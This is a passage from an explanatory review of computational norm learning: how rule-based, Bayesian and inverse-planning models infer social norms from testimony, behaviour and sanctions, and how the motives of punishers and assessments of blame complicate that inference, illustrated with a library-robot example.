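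Olson and Forbus regard the axioms as universal and argue that some societies' moral beliefs are simply wrong. Someone who disagrees could still use the design with different axioms. But no set of moral axioms can protect a learner from false information about conventions. If a prankster tells the library robot that readers must greet each other loudly, his claim conflicts with no axiom, so the system will believe him. To catch the lie, it would have to consider who was speaking and why.

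### What people say and what they believe

The most recent system in this line of work distinguishes what a person says from what she believes. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024) had defined a norm as having four parts: a behaviour, a context, an evaluation and the agent who holds the belief. In *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026), they treat a person's statements about norms as testimony, from which the system infers her normative beliefs. If Karli tells the system, "Do not share my medical records," it infers that she objects to its telling her mother about her prescriptions. They point out that this is an estimate, because Karli may be happy for her mother to know and just not have mentioned it.

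They built the method into SocialBot, a chat agent that learns what its users like and whom it may tell. It keeps each person's statements separately and resolves conflicts between them with fixed rules:

- A later permission creates an exception to a broader prohibition.
- A later prohibition cancels an earlier permission that falls entirely within it.
- A prohibition that is narrower than a permission, or only partly overlaps with it, wins wherever both apply, whichever came first.

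In one test dialogue, Plato tells SocialBot that he likes juice and soda. He then forbids it to share his drink preferences with Socrates, but allows it to share his preferences about juice. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, SocialBot refuses to answer. The permission covers only juice but names no listener, while the prohibition covers all drinks but applies only to Socrates. Both rules therefore apply to telling Socrates about juice, and the prohibition takes precedence.

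SocialBot gave the right answer in all 1,536 test dialogues, which covered every combination of conflicts that Olson and colleagues considered. But the dialogues were synthetic, and sharing preferences was the only action they tested. If a user doesn't say whether a preference may be shared, SocialBot assumes she would object. That default is sensible for private information but would be a poor one for walking or sitting. SocialBot also treats "you must share this" as permission, so it never shares a preference unprompted.

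SocialBot handles authority better than the ownership robot does, because before revealing someone's preference it checks only what that person has said. Socrates, for example, can't give permission on Plato's behalf. This works because Plato obviously has authority over his own preferences. The same check would not help with a library's phone rule, which depends on more than one person, and Olson and colleagues note that their method can't weigh the beliefs of several people.

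The systems differ in what they represent about the person giving the instruction:

| System | The speaker's normative belief | The speaker's reliability |
|---|---|---|
| EMIL-A | No, only the learner's own belief that the norm exists | Not as part of the threshold described above |
| 2015 trust framework | No | Yes, through reputation and authority |
| Ownership robot | No | No, it takes every instruction as true |
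| Sentence learner, with or without axioms | No | No, every speaker gets the same weight |
| Supermarket learner | No | No, it assumes that demonstrators never break norms |
| SocialBot | Yes, inferred from what each user has said | No, it assumes that users mean what they say |

Even SocialBot attaches no degree of confidence to a belief. It concludes either that Karli would object or that she wouldn't, although its designers call the conclusion an estimate.

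None of these systems represents the speaker's motive. Suppose a reader wants a table to himself and tells the library robot, "Do not put books on this table." The sentence learner would record a prohibition, just as it would if the librarian had said the same thing because the table was broken.

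## How can a learner tell a norm from what people simply want?

The reader who tells the library robot not to put books on his table may only want the space. The robot can learn more from people who act against their own wishes. If readers who would clearly like to spread out still keep to half a table each, a norm of sharing tables can explain their behaviour where a desire for space can't. Some learners make this kind of inference by modelling one mental state, desire.

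### Five readers or one reader five times

Suppose the robot sees a reader carry his books to a trolley at the far end of the room when he could have left them on the table. The library may require this, or he may just like things tidy. The robot gives a probability of 0.2 to each explanation and assumes these chances that he returns the books (all the numbers are only for illustration):

| | He wants to return them | He doesn't want to |
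|---|---|---|
| The library requires it | 0.95 | 0.8 |
| The library doesn't require it | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Averaged over what he might want, the probability that he returns the books is 0.83 with a requirement and 0.26 without one:

0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.83

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

By Bayes' rule, seeing him return the books raises the probability that returning them is required from 0.2 to 0.44, and the probability that he wants to return them from 0.2 to 0.49.

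If four more readers do the same, the probability of a requirement rises to 0.99. The probability that the first reader wanted to return his books falls back to 0.23, because the requirement now accounts for what he did. Statisticians call this "explaining away". But if the first reader returns his books five times and the robot sees nobody else, the probability of a requirement reaches only 0.47, because his own tidiness could explain all five returns. Five different readers are stronger evidence because they are unlikely to all be tidy by coincidence.

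The calculation assumes that the readers' desires are independent. If they all sit near the radiator because the day is cold, five readers are no better evidence of a norm than one. The most useful evidence therefore comes from actions that few people would choose without a norm.

### Do people reason like this?

Tan and Ong's *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* tests whether people separate norms from desires in this way. It uses Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. An actor either complies with a possible norm or violates it, and a judge who sees a violation either asks the actor to comply or says nothing. The network has five yes-or-no variables: whether the norm exists (N), what each person wants (D₁ and D₂) and what each person does (A₁ and A₂). The norm can influence both people's actions,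 while each person's desire influences only their own.

The judge may therefore be demanding this to enforce a norm, or because she personally wants the tray off the table. A learner with this network can avoid recording every personal dislike as a norm.

Tan and Ong compared three versions:

- **Fully connected.** The norm influences actions directly and also changes what people want.
- **Joint effect.** The norm and desires both influence actions, but the norm doesn't change what people want.
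- **Desire mediation.** The norm influences actions only by changing what people want.

They also tested two cut-down models, one with only desires and one with only norms.

The participants were 200 Americans recruited online. In one story, Bailey leaves a tray on a restaurant table while Casey watches. In the other, Avery drops paper in the street in front of Darcy. Four groups gave the probabilities that the models needed, such as how likely Bailey would be to return the tray if there were a norm but Bailey didn't want to. A fifth group learned what the characters did and judged how likely the norm and the desires were. The table shows how closely each model's predictions correlated with the fifth group's average answers, where 1 would be a perfect fit:

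| Model | Tray | Littering |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Joint effect | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Desire mediation | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Desires only | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norms only | 0.384 | 0.461 |

The fully connected model fitted best on average (0.939, against 0.931 and 0.905), but it was the worst of the three main models in the tray story, where it only tied with the desires-only model. The desires-only model can't predict whether people think a norm exists, so its score presumably covers only their judgements about desires.

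The first four groups' answers are better evidence for the fully connected model. People thought Bailey and Casey would be more likely to want the tray returned if there was a norm, which counts against the joint effect model. They also thought a norm made compliance more likely whatever the person wanted, which counts against desire mediation.

The fifth group combined evidence from both characters. They thought the norm less likely after Bailey left the tray, then more likely again if Casey asked Bailey to return it.

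People reason about relationships in a similar way. In *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026), participants who saw two characters share something in a risky way inferred that the two were close and that a safer way would have taken more effort.

### Norms in a world of apples

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, by Ninell Oldenburg and Tan Zhi-Xuan (the Tan of the tray study), applies the idea to agents that act over many steps. They introduce norm-augmented Markov games, in which each agent has beliefs about which norms the others follow and loses reward for breaking a norm it believes in. For each norm that an action violates, the agent's expected loss is:

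probability that the norm holds × cost of violating it

The norms are either prohibitions or obligations. A prohibition consists of an action and an effect that the action must not have, such as moving onto a square that holds apples in someone else's territory. An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, when more than 30% of the river is dirty, an agent that looks like a cleaner must clean it within 20 steps.

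To judge whether a norm exists, the learner works out how good each action a would be for another agent if the norm held. This value is Q(a). The learner assumes the agent chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(Q(a)), so better actions are more likely, but the agent sometimes makes a poor choice.

Suppose an agent can take an apple from someone else's territory or walk past it. In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's settings, an apple is worth 1 and violating a prohibition subtracts 1. If nothing else matters, taking the apple is worth 1 without the norm and 0 with it, while walking past is worth 0 either way. The agent then walks past with probability 0.27 if there is no norm and 0.5 if there is one. Each time the agent walks past, the learner's odds that the norm exists rise by a factor of about 1.86. The learner gives every candidate norm an initial probability of 0.05 and accepts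 it once that probability reaches 0.95, so in this simplified case it would need to see the agent walk past an apple ten times. Seeing the agent walk past an empty square gives the learner no evidence about this norm.

The learner combines evidence from different agents because it assumes they all follow the same norms, whatever each of them wants. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call this assumption shared normativity.

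### What the newcomer learned

They tested the learner in Melting Pot, DeepMind's collection of simulated worlds for groups of agents. In their version, agents eat apples, which regrow more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. The agents are cleaners, farmers or "egalitarians", and each has its own territory. Three experienced agents followed five norms, and no agent sanctioned another. A newcomer had 300 steps to identify those norms among 68 candidates.

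After 300 steps, the newcomer had accepted 83% of the real norms on average, but only 32% of the norms it had accepted were real, or roughly four real norms and nine false ones. The share that were real had fallen from 47% a quarter of the way through, so more observation made the newcomer less selective. When the experienced agents followed only one norm, just 6% of the norms the newcomer accepted were real.

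Some of these errors are less serious than they look. If cleaners must clean the river when it is 30% dirty, it follows that they must clean it when it is 40% dirty, but the second rule counts as a false norm. The learner accepts both because it updates each norm separately, so the first rule can't explain away the evidence for the second.

Other errors would matter more in practice. The cleaners rarely let the river get more than 55% dirty, so the newcomer hardly ever saw anyone move when the river was that dirty and concluded that moving was forbidden at those times. It also missed the farmers' real obligation to pay the cleaners, giving it an average probability of only 0.4. Farmers had to chase the cleaners to pay them and often failed, which the newcomer took as evidence against the obligation.

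### Turnover and new norms

A second experiment tested whether norms survive when agents die and newcomers replace them. It started with six agents, three of whom knew the norms. A prohibition on eating too many apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps. Obligations were much less durable, and didn't reliably survive even when agents lived for 600 steps.

Obligations applied only to particular roles, and each role had two agents, so a new agent had only one example to learn from. Every ten steps, the agents also randomly selected which norms to follow, weighted by how probable they thought each one was. They could therefore abandon an obligation partway through, which gave others even less evidence that it existed.

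Leibo and colleagues conjecture that populations with established norms tend to keep them, because sanctions encourage both compliance and further sanctioning. The lost obligations don't refute this, since these agents had no sanctions. But they suggest that compliance alone may not sustain a norm if people rarely have occasion to comply.

In a third experiment, three agents started without any norms. Each agent tried out norms it thought might exist, which gave the others evidence for those norms, and all three came to agree on some of them. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan measured agreement with the geometric mean of the agents' beliefs, which is high only if all of them are confident. If two agents give a norm a probability of 0.99 and the third gives it 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.66 but the geometric mean is 0.21. The published curves cover only the five leading norms that ended above 0.95,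 so they show that agreement can happen, but not how often.

Many of the new norms were useless, such as a ban on moving while facing east. The paper reports this ban in "0.46%" of runs, but there were only 13 runs, so the figure must be a proportion of 0.46, or six runs. The agents had no reason to drop the ban, because they lost reward whenever they broke a norm they believed in, even a useless one.

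### Is this faster than learning from sanctions?

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan say their method needs orders of magnitude less experience than learning norms from sanctions without a model of the world. They compare their 300 steps with the "millions of steps" reported for earlier systems, which they did not run themselves.

In *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020) studied 24 agents that had to agree on which colour of berry to plant. The agents began without knowing how their world worked and had no existing convention to learn. The Classifier Norm Model, which needed hundreds of millions of steps, is a closer comparison because it learns from a record of sanctions, but it too had to learn how to get around and find food.

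The gap is so large that the Bayesian method probably does need less experience. But the Bayesian newcomer already had a model of the world, the other agents' rewards, a list of possible norms and a motive to comply. It is unknown how much of the saving comes from this head start and how much from the way it infers norms. The method also needs more computation, because the newcomer has to plan for every agent it watches.

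Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's experiments don't show that a learner can do without sanctions. They left sanctions out partly because designers can often give machines a motivation to comply. They suggest adding sanctions later, both as evidence of a norm and as a reason to follow it. Evidence from sanctions may be important for other kinds of learner. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put language-model agents into simulated communities with hidden norms and found that watching others comply hardly improved the agents' beliefs about those norms.

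### When the learner is wrong about what people want

The method depends on knowing what others want, and Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan gave their newcomer this information. Vinitsky and colleagues point out that people can't broadcast their rewards, and companies may be unable to share their agents' rewards. A library robot would have to infer readers' desires from the same behaviour it uses to infer norms. If it gets their desires wrong, it can infer bans that don't exist, just as plan recognition can.

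### When the norms are not shared

Shared normativity can also mislead a learner when a community disagrees. Suppose half the agents always walk past apples in other agents' territory and the other half always take them. In the simplified example above, each apple left alone multiplies the odds of the norm by 1.86, and each apple taken multiplies them by 0.68. Together, one of each multiplies the odds by about 1.27, so after 25 such pairs the learner is more than 95% sure that everyone follows the norm. If a violation cost 3 instead of 1, the same behaviour would convince it that there was no norm. It never concludes that the community is split, because it doesn't consider that possibility.

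The rules can refer to visible roles, so the learner could cope if all the cleaners followed one norm and all the farmers another. Referring to roles would not help in a library where regular visitors and newcomers follow different norms but look the same.

When agents in a simulated group assume that they share norms, the assumption can become true, because they adjust to each other until they agree. But a robot's assumption that human readers agree about phone calls won't make them agree.

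People deal with such differences partly by talking. In *Preservation and loss of algorithmic structure in experimental diffusion of joint-action norms* (Yu and Thompson, 2026), 674 pairs of people chose spaces in a virtual car park. Partners got a discount if they chose different spaces of the same colour and paid a high cost if they chose the same space. Each person had first learned one of three strategies from earlier players. When partners had learned different strategies and couldn't discuss them, the strategies tended to disappear or become simpler. The simpler versions were less fair, because one partner always got the better deal. A chance to chat halfway through helped preserve the original strategies. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's newcomer, by contrast, can't ask anyone what they think the rule is.

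### The mental states still missing

Tan and Ong's model infers desires, and Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner uses desires to work out which norms people follow, assigning each norm a probability. So the objection that norm learners ignore mental states does not apply to all of them. Neither model, however, infers what a particular person thinks is right.

They also leave out factual beliefs. If every reader avoids the most comfortable chair because they know it is broken, a robot without that information will infer that sitting there may be prohibited. They leave out intentions too, so the newcomer could not distinguish a farmer who tried to pay from one who never meant to.

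The models also don't represent what people believe about each other's opinions. *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) describes the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's distinction between empirical expectations, about what others will do, and normative expectations, about what others think people ought to do. The beliefs in a norm-augmented Markov game are empirical expectations, since they concern which norms the other agents will follow. Readers who don't mind phone calls might all go out to the corridor to make theirs because each thinks the others would mind, just as the landlords misjudged each other's views. The robot would see people inconvenience themselves and infer a ban, without finding out that nobody in the room supports it.

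## What does a sanction reveal about the person who imposes it?

Punishing someone is an action, so a learner can try to infer what the punisher wanted from it. Cranefield and colleagues' Bayesian learner used one small probability to account for all sanctions imposed for motives other than enforcing a norm. This works only if such sanctions are rare and have nothing in common.

### Why people punish when nobody broke a norm

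Nathan Lloyd and Peter Lewis, of Ontario Tech University, call it naive to assume that a sanction signals what others think people ought to do. In *Why Was I Sanctioned?*, a short paper in *ToM4AI 2025*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025), they collect other explanations from earlier research:

- The punisher made a mistake, for example by believing that someone cheated who did not.
- The sanction came late, and was for something the target did earlier.
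- Somebody who had been punished took blind revenge.
- The target of an earlier punishment retaliated strategically against the punisher, which researchers call counter-punishment.

Lloyd and Lewis cite *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) on error, delay and blind revenge. Its experiments dealt with common resources, such as fisheries, and in some versions participants could sanction each other repeatedly.

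Any of these would mislead a learner that looks for the cause of a sanction in the moments before it. If a reader snaps at the librarian because she told him off an hour ago, it seems to the library robot that he is penalising her for whatever she is doing now, such as pushing a trolley. Revenge can also go on for a long time. According to *Evolution of flexibility and rigidity in retaliatory punishment* (Morris, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017), people punish in retribution with surprisingly little regard for whether it works. A feud could therefore expose a learner to many sanctions that don't reflect any norm.

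People also punish for the sake of their image. Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2022), in *Modeling punishment as a rational communicative social action*, review several experiments that show this. In one, participants had $0.50 and could spend up to $0.45 to punish a person who had divided money unfairly with a stranger. They punished more often, and more heavily, when an observer would later decide whether to trust them with money. In another, an audience again made people more likely to punish, but the effect was smaller if they had already had a chance to look generous by helping someone. In a third, people were less willing to punish when they would receive a small payment for it, presumably because they didn't want to seem greedy.

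To explain these results, Radkani and colleagues add a term for reputation to the punisher's other reasons:

U(a) = U_base(a) + α_reputation × P(impression | a)

U_base(a) is what action a is worth to the punisher without an audience, P(impression | a) is the probability that observers will form the impression she wants, and α_reputation is how much she cares about making that impression. The model reproduces the pattern of the experiments, but its parameter values were chosen by hand, without a search for the best fit, so the match shows only that reputation could explain the results.

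People punish an unfair split more often when others are watching, even though the split is equally unfair when nobody is. A learner that judged a norm's strength by how often people punish violations would therefore conclude that the norm was stronger in front of an audience.

### Working backwards from a punishment

In their 2025 paper on what people learn from punishment, Radkani and colleagues model an observer who considers the norm and the punisher's motives together. The observer starts from an idea of how an authority chooses among possible responses, including doing nothing. For each response p, the authority considers three consequences:

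- U_target(p) is the effect on the target. It is zero if she does nothing and more negative the more the punishment hurts.
- U_justice(p) is how well the response fits the act.
- U_self(p) is the direct cost or benefit to herself.

Her motives determine how much each consequence counts:

U_total(p) = α_target × U_target(p) + α₀ × α_justice × U_justice(p) + α₁ × α_self × U_self(p)

The weight α_target is her bias, which runs from −0.5 if she wants to hurt the target to 0.5 if she wants to protect him. Her concern for justice (α_justice) and her selfishness (α_self) run from 0 to 1. The constants α₀ and α₁ set the scale.

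How well a response fits the act depends on how harsh it seems:

harshness(p) = η_w × wrongness − η_t × U_target(p) + h₀

The constants η_w, η_t and h₀ come from participants' ratings. A punishment should seem harsher the more it hurts and less harsh the worse the act was, so η_w has to be negative. If harshness is zero or below, U_justice(p) equals the harshness. If harshness is above zero, U_justice(p) is −γ × harshness, where the constant γ sets how much an excessive punishment counts compared with a lenient one. A proportionate response scores 0 and all others score less.

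The authority then chooses response p with probability proportional to exp(β × U_total(p)), where β controls how reliably she picks the best option. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's newcomer used the same kind of rule to predict whether agents would take apples. Finally, the observer runs the whole thing backwards with Bayes' rule:

P(wrongness, motives | p) ∝ P(p | wrongness, motives) × P(wrongness, motives)

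"Motives" stands for all three α weights, and the observer also considers how much each response hurts the target and burdens the authority. One punishment therefore changes four beliefs at once, and how each one changes depends on what the observer already thought about the other three.

A smaller version shows how this works. Suppose a librarian can ignore a phone call, tell the caller off or throw him out, which causes him 0, 1 or 2 units of harm. A harmless call deserves 0 and a serious one deserves 2. A fair librarian loses one unit of utility for every unit by which she misses the deserved amount, while a biased one gains a unit for every unit of harm and doesn't care what the caller deserves. With β set to 1, they choose as follows:

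| | Ignore | Tell off | Throw out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair librarian, harmless call | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Fair librarian, serious call | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Biased librarian, any call | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 |

The librarian throws the caller out while Anna and Ben watch. Anna is certain that the librarian is fair but thinks the call was equally likely to be serious or harmless. Her probability that it was serious rises to 0.67 / (0.67 + 0.09) = 0.88. Ben is certain that the call was harmless but thinks the librarian is equally likely to be fair or biased. By the same calculation, his probability that she is biased rises to 0.88, and neither he nor Anna has made a mistake in reasoning.

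### Do people reason like the model?

Radkani and colleagues tested the model in three preregistered online experiments with 1,254 American adults (358, 535 and 361). They invented societies with unfamiliar acts and punishments to limit the influence of participants' existing opinions. In one society, Paji catches Tudo "daxing" and can take away all, half or none of Tudo's "jats". Participants rated how wrong the act was and how just, biased and selfish the authority was, using seven-point scales with an "I don't know" option. They gave these ratings before learning the authority's response and again for each of the three possible responses.

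The first experiment varied what participants knew about the act or the authority. When participants knew nothing about the act but believed the authority cared about justice, they rated the act about 1.3 points more wrong if the authority punished it than if the authority did nothing. The effect was about half as large when they had read that the authority did not particularly care about justice.

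People who already had a firm view of the act learned more about the authority. If they thought the act was wrong, they rated an authority who punished it 2.2 points more concerned with justice than one who did not. If they thought the act was harmless, they saw an authority who punished it as less just.

In the second experiment, the authority was either an ally or a competitor of the target. People generally learned more about the act when an ally punished it or a competitor left it unpunished, because they didn't expect either response. The effect was clear when they had no other information, but fell just short of statistical significance when they already believed that the authority was just.

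In the third experiment, punishing went against the authority's interests, served them or did neither. The more her response went against her own interests, the less selfish she seemed. Her interests made no difference to how wrong people thought the act she was responding to was. But people already knew from the scenarios whether that act was wrong, so the experiment can't show how a newcomer who doesn't know the rule would treat a punisher who benefits from enforcing it.

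The researchers set the model's parameters using the first experiment alone, then predicted how beliefs would change in the other two. For comparison, they used simple regressions that predicted each belief directly from the harm to the target, with or without the consequences for the authority. The table shows how closely the predictions correlated with people's answers:

| Belief about | Inverse-planning model | Better of the two regressions |
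|---|---|---|
| Wrongness of the act | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Concern for justice | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Bias | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Selfishness | 0.65 | 0.49 |

The model's advantage is considerable, especially since it had to predict all four beliefs with the same parameters, while each regression had to predict only one. But the model was compared with people's average answers, which can follow Bayes' rule more closely than any individual does. People also thought authorities who punished unjustly were more selfish, even when the model didn't predict it. And the participants were judging hypothetical cases, so we don't know how much these inferences would change what they do.

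### The same punishment can divide observers

In a fourth experiment, Radkani and colleagues showed people the same authority harshly punishing four people for daxing on four consecutive days. One group of 57 had read that daxing was harmful and wrong. A second group of 52 knew nothing about daxing but believed that the authority cared about justice. By the fourth day, these two groups agreed that daxing was wrong and that the authority was just.

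A third group of 56 had read that daxing was harmless. After the four punishments, their average rating of its wrongness was still 2 points below that of the group who had read that it was wrong. Seeing the punishments also led the two groups to disagree about the authority. Neither had any information about her motives at first, but they ended up 1.7 points apart on how much she cared about justice.

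None of the experiments made people think better of an act because an authority had punished it, but that can happen outside the laboratory. In an earlier paper, Radkani and colleagues describe a 2005 study of young adults and illegal music sharing. When sanctions were more severe, those who had never shared files judged sharing more unethical, while those who had shared files judged it less unethical. The model could predict this backlash only if its observers suspected that the authority gains something by suppressing acts that are right.

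Artificial learners could disagree in the same way. Two library robots with the same recordings and the same algorithm might learn different rules if one robot's designer assumed librarians are fair and the other's assumed they pick on people.

### What artificial learners do with motives

The inverse-planning model describes human observers, and no artificial norm learner seems to have adopted it. Adapting it would take some work. The researchers could ask participants how much it hurts to lose half one's jats, but a robot would have to judge for itself how much a cold look hurts and what the person giving it stands to lose.

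A program by Lloyd and Lewis, in *Constraint-driven abductive explanations as a mechanism for reflective normative reasoning*, comes closest. It uses abduction, reasoning from an event to its possible causes. In their example, the residents of a street expect each other to bring in their bins after the rubbish collection, and someone sanctions a resident. The program returns two kinds of explanation: either the resident failed to bring in his bin, or the sanction had no justification represented in the program.

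The second explanation is consistent with spite, error and revenge, but doesn't distinguish between them. The program also can't choose between its explanations, because it attaches no probabilities to them. Lloyd and Lewis leave that choice to future work.

*Reading the Room* (2026) describes a module for language-model agents that records, for each member of a group, what that member seems to believe the norm is and whether they are teaching or enforcing it. The module has no place to record the member's reasons, and its instructions say that everyone the agent watches knows the norm. An agent that followed these instructions could mistake a sanction motivated by a personal grudge for enforcement of the norm.

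### A librarian who may be hostile

Even a simple model of motives changes what the library robot should conclude. In the basic calculation, the probability of a scolding was 0.6 if there was a phone ban and 0.05 if there wasn't, so one scolding raised the probability of a ban from 0.2 to 0.75.

Now suppose there is also a probability of 0.3 that the librarian is hostile and scolds callers with probability 0.6 whatever the norm. Whether she is hostile doesn't depend on whether there is a ban. If there is a ban, she scolds with probability 0.6 either way. If there isn't, the probability is:

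0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.215

After one scolding, the probability of a ban is therefore:

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.215) = 0.12 / 0.292 ≈ 0.41

The robot has also learned that the librarian is more likely to be hostile. The probability has risen from 0.3 to (0.3 × 0.6) / 0.292, or about 0.62.

Suppose the robot then sees her scold four more callers, making five in a row. Assume that she is either hostile throughout or not at all, and that, given her motive and the norm, each scolding is independent of the others. The probability of five scoldings is 0.6⁵ = 0.0778 if there is a ban. If there isn't, it is:

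0.3 × 0.6⁵ + 0.7 × 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0233

The probability of a ban becomes:

(0.2 × 0.0778) / (0.2 × 0.0778 + 0.8 × 0.0233) ≈ 0.45

Four more scoldings have raised the robot's probability of a ban by only 0.04, and a hundred more would add almost nothing. Without a ban, only a hostile librarian would scold so many callers. That leaves two explanations, a ban (0.2) or a hostile librarian and no ban (0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24), and further scoldings fit both equally well. A robot that ignored the librarian's motives would multiply its odds of a ban by 12 after each scolding and end up more than 99.99% sure of it.

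If five different librarians scold one caller each, the result is very different. This time, assume that each librarian's hostility is independent of the others' as well as of the norm. The probability of five scoldings without a ban is then 0.215⁵, or about 0.00046, and the probability of a ban becomes:

(0.2 × 0.0778) / (0.2 × 0.0778 + 0.8 × 0.00046) ≈ 0.98

### Do motives average out?

These figures bear on a common-sense reply to Olson and Forbus, which is that a learner could ignore what people are thinking and simply collect more observations, because one person's bad mood and another's grudge will average out. The case of five librarians with independent motives supports this reply. They are unlikely to all be hostile, so the robot can be confident of the ban without working out what any of them was thinking.

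The robot still needs a reasonable idea of how common hostility is. Suppose there is no ban, and the robot watches many callers, each with a different librarian. If 30% of librarians are hostile, about 21 or 22 callers in every 100 get scolded. A robot that assumes a stray-scolding rate of 5% will still reach the right answer, because the silences outweigh the scoldings. But if half the librarians are hostile, 32 or 33 callers in every 100 get scolded. The same robot then becomes almost certain of a ban that doesn't exist, and watching more callers makes it more certain.

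The reply fails when people share a motive. Suppose all five callers were teenagers, and the librarians either all resent teenagers or none of them do. Five scoldings are then no more evidence of a ban than one, and the probability of a ban is back to 0.45. Even if the robot sees only a 10% chance that the librarians share a motive, and otherwise treats them as independent, the five scoldings raise the probability to 0.88 instead of 0.98. It can't rise above 0.89 however many more librarians scold callers.

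Many observations can also come from very few people. In Savarimuthu and colleagues' park, four of the 100 agents did all the punishing, so a newcomer could see hundreds of sanctions and still have only four independent sources. Sanctions in a chain of counter-punishment aren't independent either, because each one sets off the next.

A learner that models motives can look for observations that distinguish between them. For example, it can give more weight to a rebuke between friends, as people did in the second experiment. If the chance that the librarian is hostile to the caller is 0.05 for a friend and 0.3 for a stranger, one scolding raises the probability that there is a ban to 0.66 when the caller is a friend, compared with 0.41 when the caller is a stranger.

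The robot could also watch how the librarian treats people who aren't on the phone. Suppose a hostile librarian would scold even a silent reader with probability 0.6, and any other librarian would do so with probability 0.05. After the five scoldings, the robot sees her walk past three silent readers without scolding them. The probability of a ban rises from 0.45 to 0.89. No number of further scoldings from her could have raised it that high. This works only if her hostility extends to everyone. If she only dislikes phones, she will leave silent readers alone whether or not the library has a ban, and the robot will have to watch her colleagues or ask her whose rule it is.

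## How do intentions and excuses change what blame and praise show?

Even a fair librarian reacts differently to different phone calls. If her library bans calls and a man with chest pains phones for an ambulance from his table, she will probably let him talk. A robot that sees her do nothing would be wrong to conclude that calls are allowed, because her reaction depends on the rule, why he called and whether he had a better option.

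### What people consider before they blame someone

In *Moral Judgments*, Malle (2021) separates judgements about norms from judgements of wrongness. A norm judgement concerns a kind of action, such as making calls in a library, and people often make it before anybody has acted. A judgement of wrongness concerns something a person did, almost always on purpose. In a random sample of 100 uses of "morally wrong" from a large collection of American English, Malle found only one that referred to arguably unintentional behaviour.

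A harmful act can break a general prohibition without being wrong if there is a good reason for it. In Malle's example, a father hurts his daughter while pulling sea urchin spines out of her foot to prevent an infection.

Malle and two co-authors proposed a "path model" of blame in 2014. *Inference from social evaluation* (Davis, Allen and colleagues, 2025) explains that in this model, what people consider next depends on whether the act was intentional. Suppose a phone rings loudly in the reading room. If its owner left the sound on deliberately, people consider his reasons, such as a sick child at school. If he forgot to turn it off, they consider whether he was obliged to prevent the noise and whether he could have. According to Kupfer et al., people also judge unintended harm by how likely it was and how much care the person took.

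The evidence that Kupfer et al. review suggests how much each type of judgement depends on the target's mind and on the outcome:

| Judgement | Role of the target's mind | Role of the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | Large: mainly whether they wanted and expected harm | Small |
| Blame | Large: intention, control and carelessness all matter | Considerable: the same reckless act earns more blame if it does more harm |
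| Punishment | Considerable | Considerable, even after allowing for how careless the person seemed |
| Praise | Smaller than for blame, although motives matter | Considerable: people still give praise for good results that were beyond the person's control |

Suppose two readers each put a full cup of coffee next to an old book, and one cup tips over. The librarian may scold only the reader whose coffee spilled, although both took the same risk. A robot that compared the two cases could learn a rule against spilling coffee but miss the rule against bringing it into the library.

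Excuses also work better for some people than for others. In one study in the review, strong political partisans in the United States made less allowance for an accident or a good reason when the offender belonged to the other side. Participants under mental load also judged accidental harms more severely, though they could still recognise them as accidental. A learner would therefore have to expect less leniency from someone who is busy, such as a librarian with a queue at her desk.

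### A formula for blameworthiness

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, turn some of these considerations into a number between 0 and 1. They start from the difference an action made to a bad outcome. If the person did a and could have done b, this difference is:

δ = max(0, P(outcome if a) − P(outcome if b))

Avoiding the outcome may have been too much to ask, however. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, δ is 1, but few people would blame Bob for staying alive. The formula therefore reduces blame when the alternative would have cost more:

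blameworthiness of a relative to b = δ × [N − max(0, c(b) − c(a))] / N

Here c is the expected cost of an action, such as effort or danger. N is a number larger than the cost of any option, and a larger N gives costs less weight. When there are several alternatives, the person's blameworthiness is the highest value any of them gives.

Suppose that a call at the table disturbs other readers with probability 0.9, and a call in the corridor with probability 0.1, so δ is 0.8. Let N be 10 and the cost of staying at the table 0. For a healthy caller, walking to the corridor costs 1, and his blameworthiness for the disturbance is:

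0.8 × (10 − 1) / 10 = 0.72

For the man with chest pains, the walk is dangerous and costs 9:

0.8 × (10 − 9) / 10 = 0.08

If he could also have whispered, at a cost of 2 and with a 0.4 probability of disturbing anyone, the result rises to 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

The definition doesn't determine how forgiving to be. If N were 100 instead of 10, and the corridor were his only alternative, the sick man's blameworthiness would be 0.73. A robot using this formula to predict scoldings would have to estimate N for each librarian. It would also need to know which outcomes she minds, because the formula takes the bad outcome as given.

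Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner sometimes use the probabilities a person should have had instead of the person's own. For example, a drunk driver may sincerely believe that an accident is unlikely, or a doctor may think a drug is safe because he was too lazy to read the warnings. By the same reasoning, a visitor who walked past a large "No phones" sign can't excuse himself by saying he didn't know.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention separately from blameworthiness. Roughly, a person intends an outcome if they would have had no reason to act had the action not affected that outcome. Under these definitions, blameworthiness doesn't depend on intention, but praiseworthiness is zero for any outcome the person did not intend. This fits poorly with the evidence reviewed by Kupfer et al., where perceived intent raised blame for bad behaviour more than it raised praise for good behaviour. Halpern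 and Kleiman-Weiner offer their definition of praise tentatively and hope to test how people assign it.

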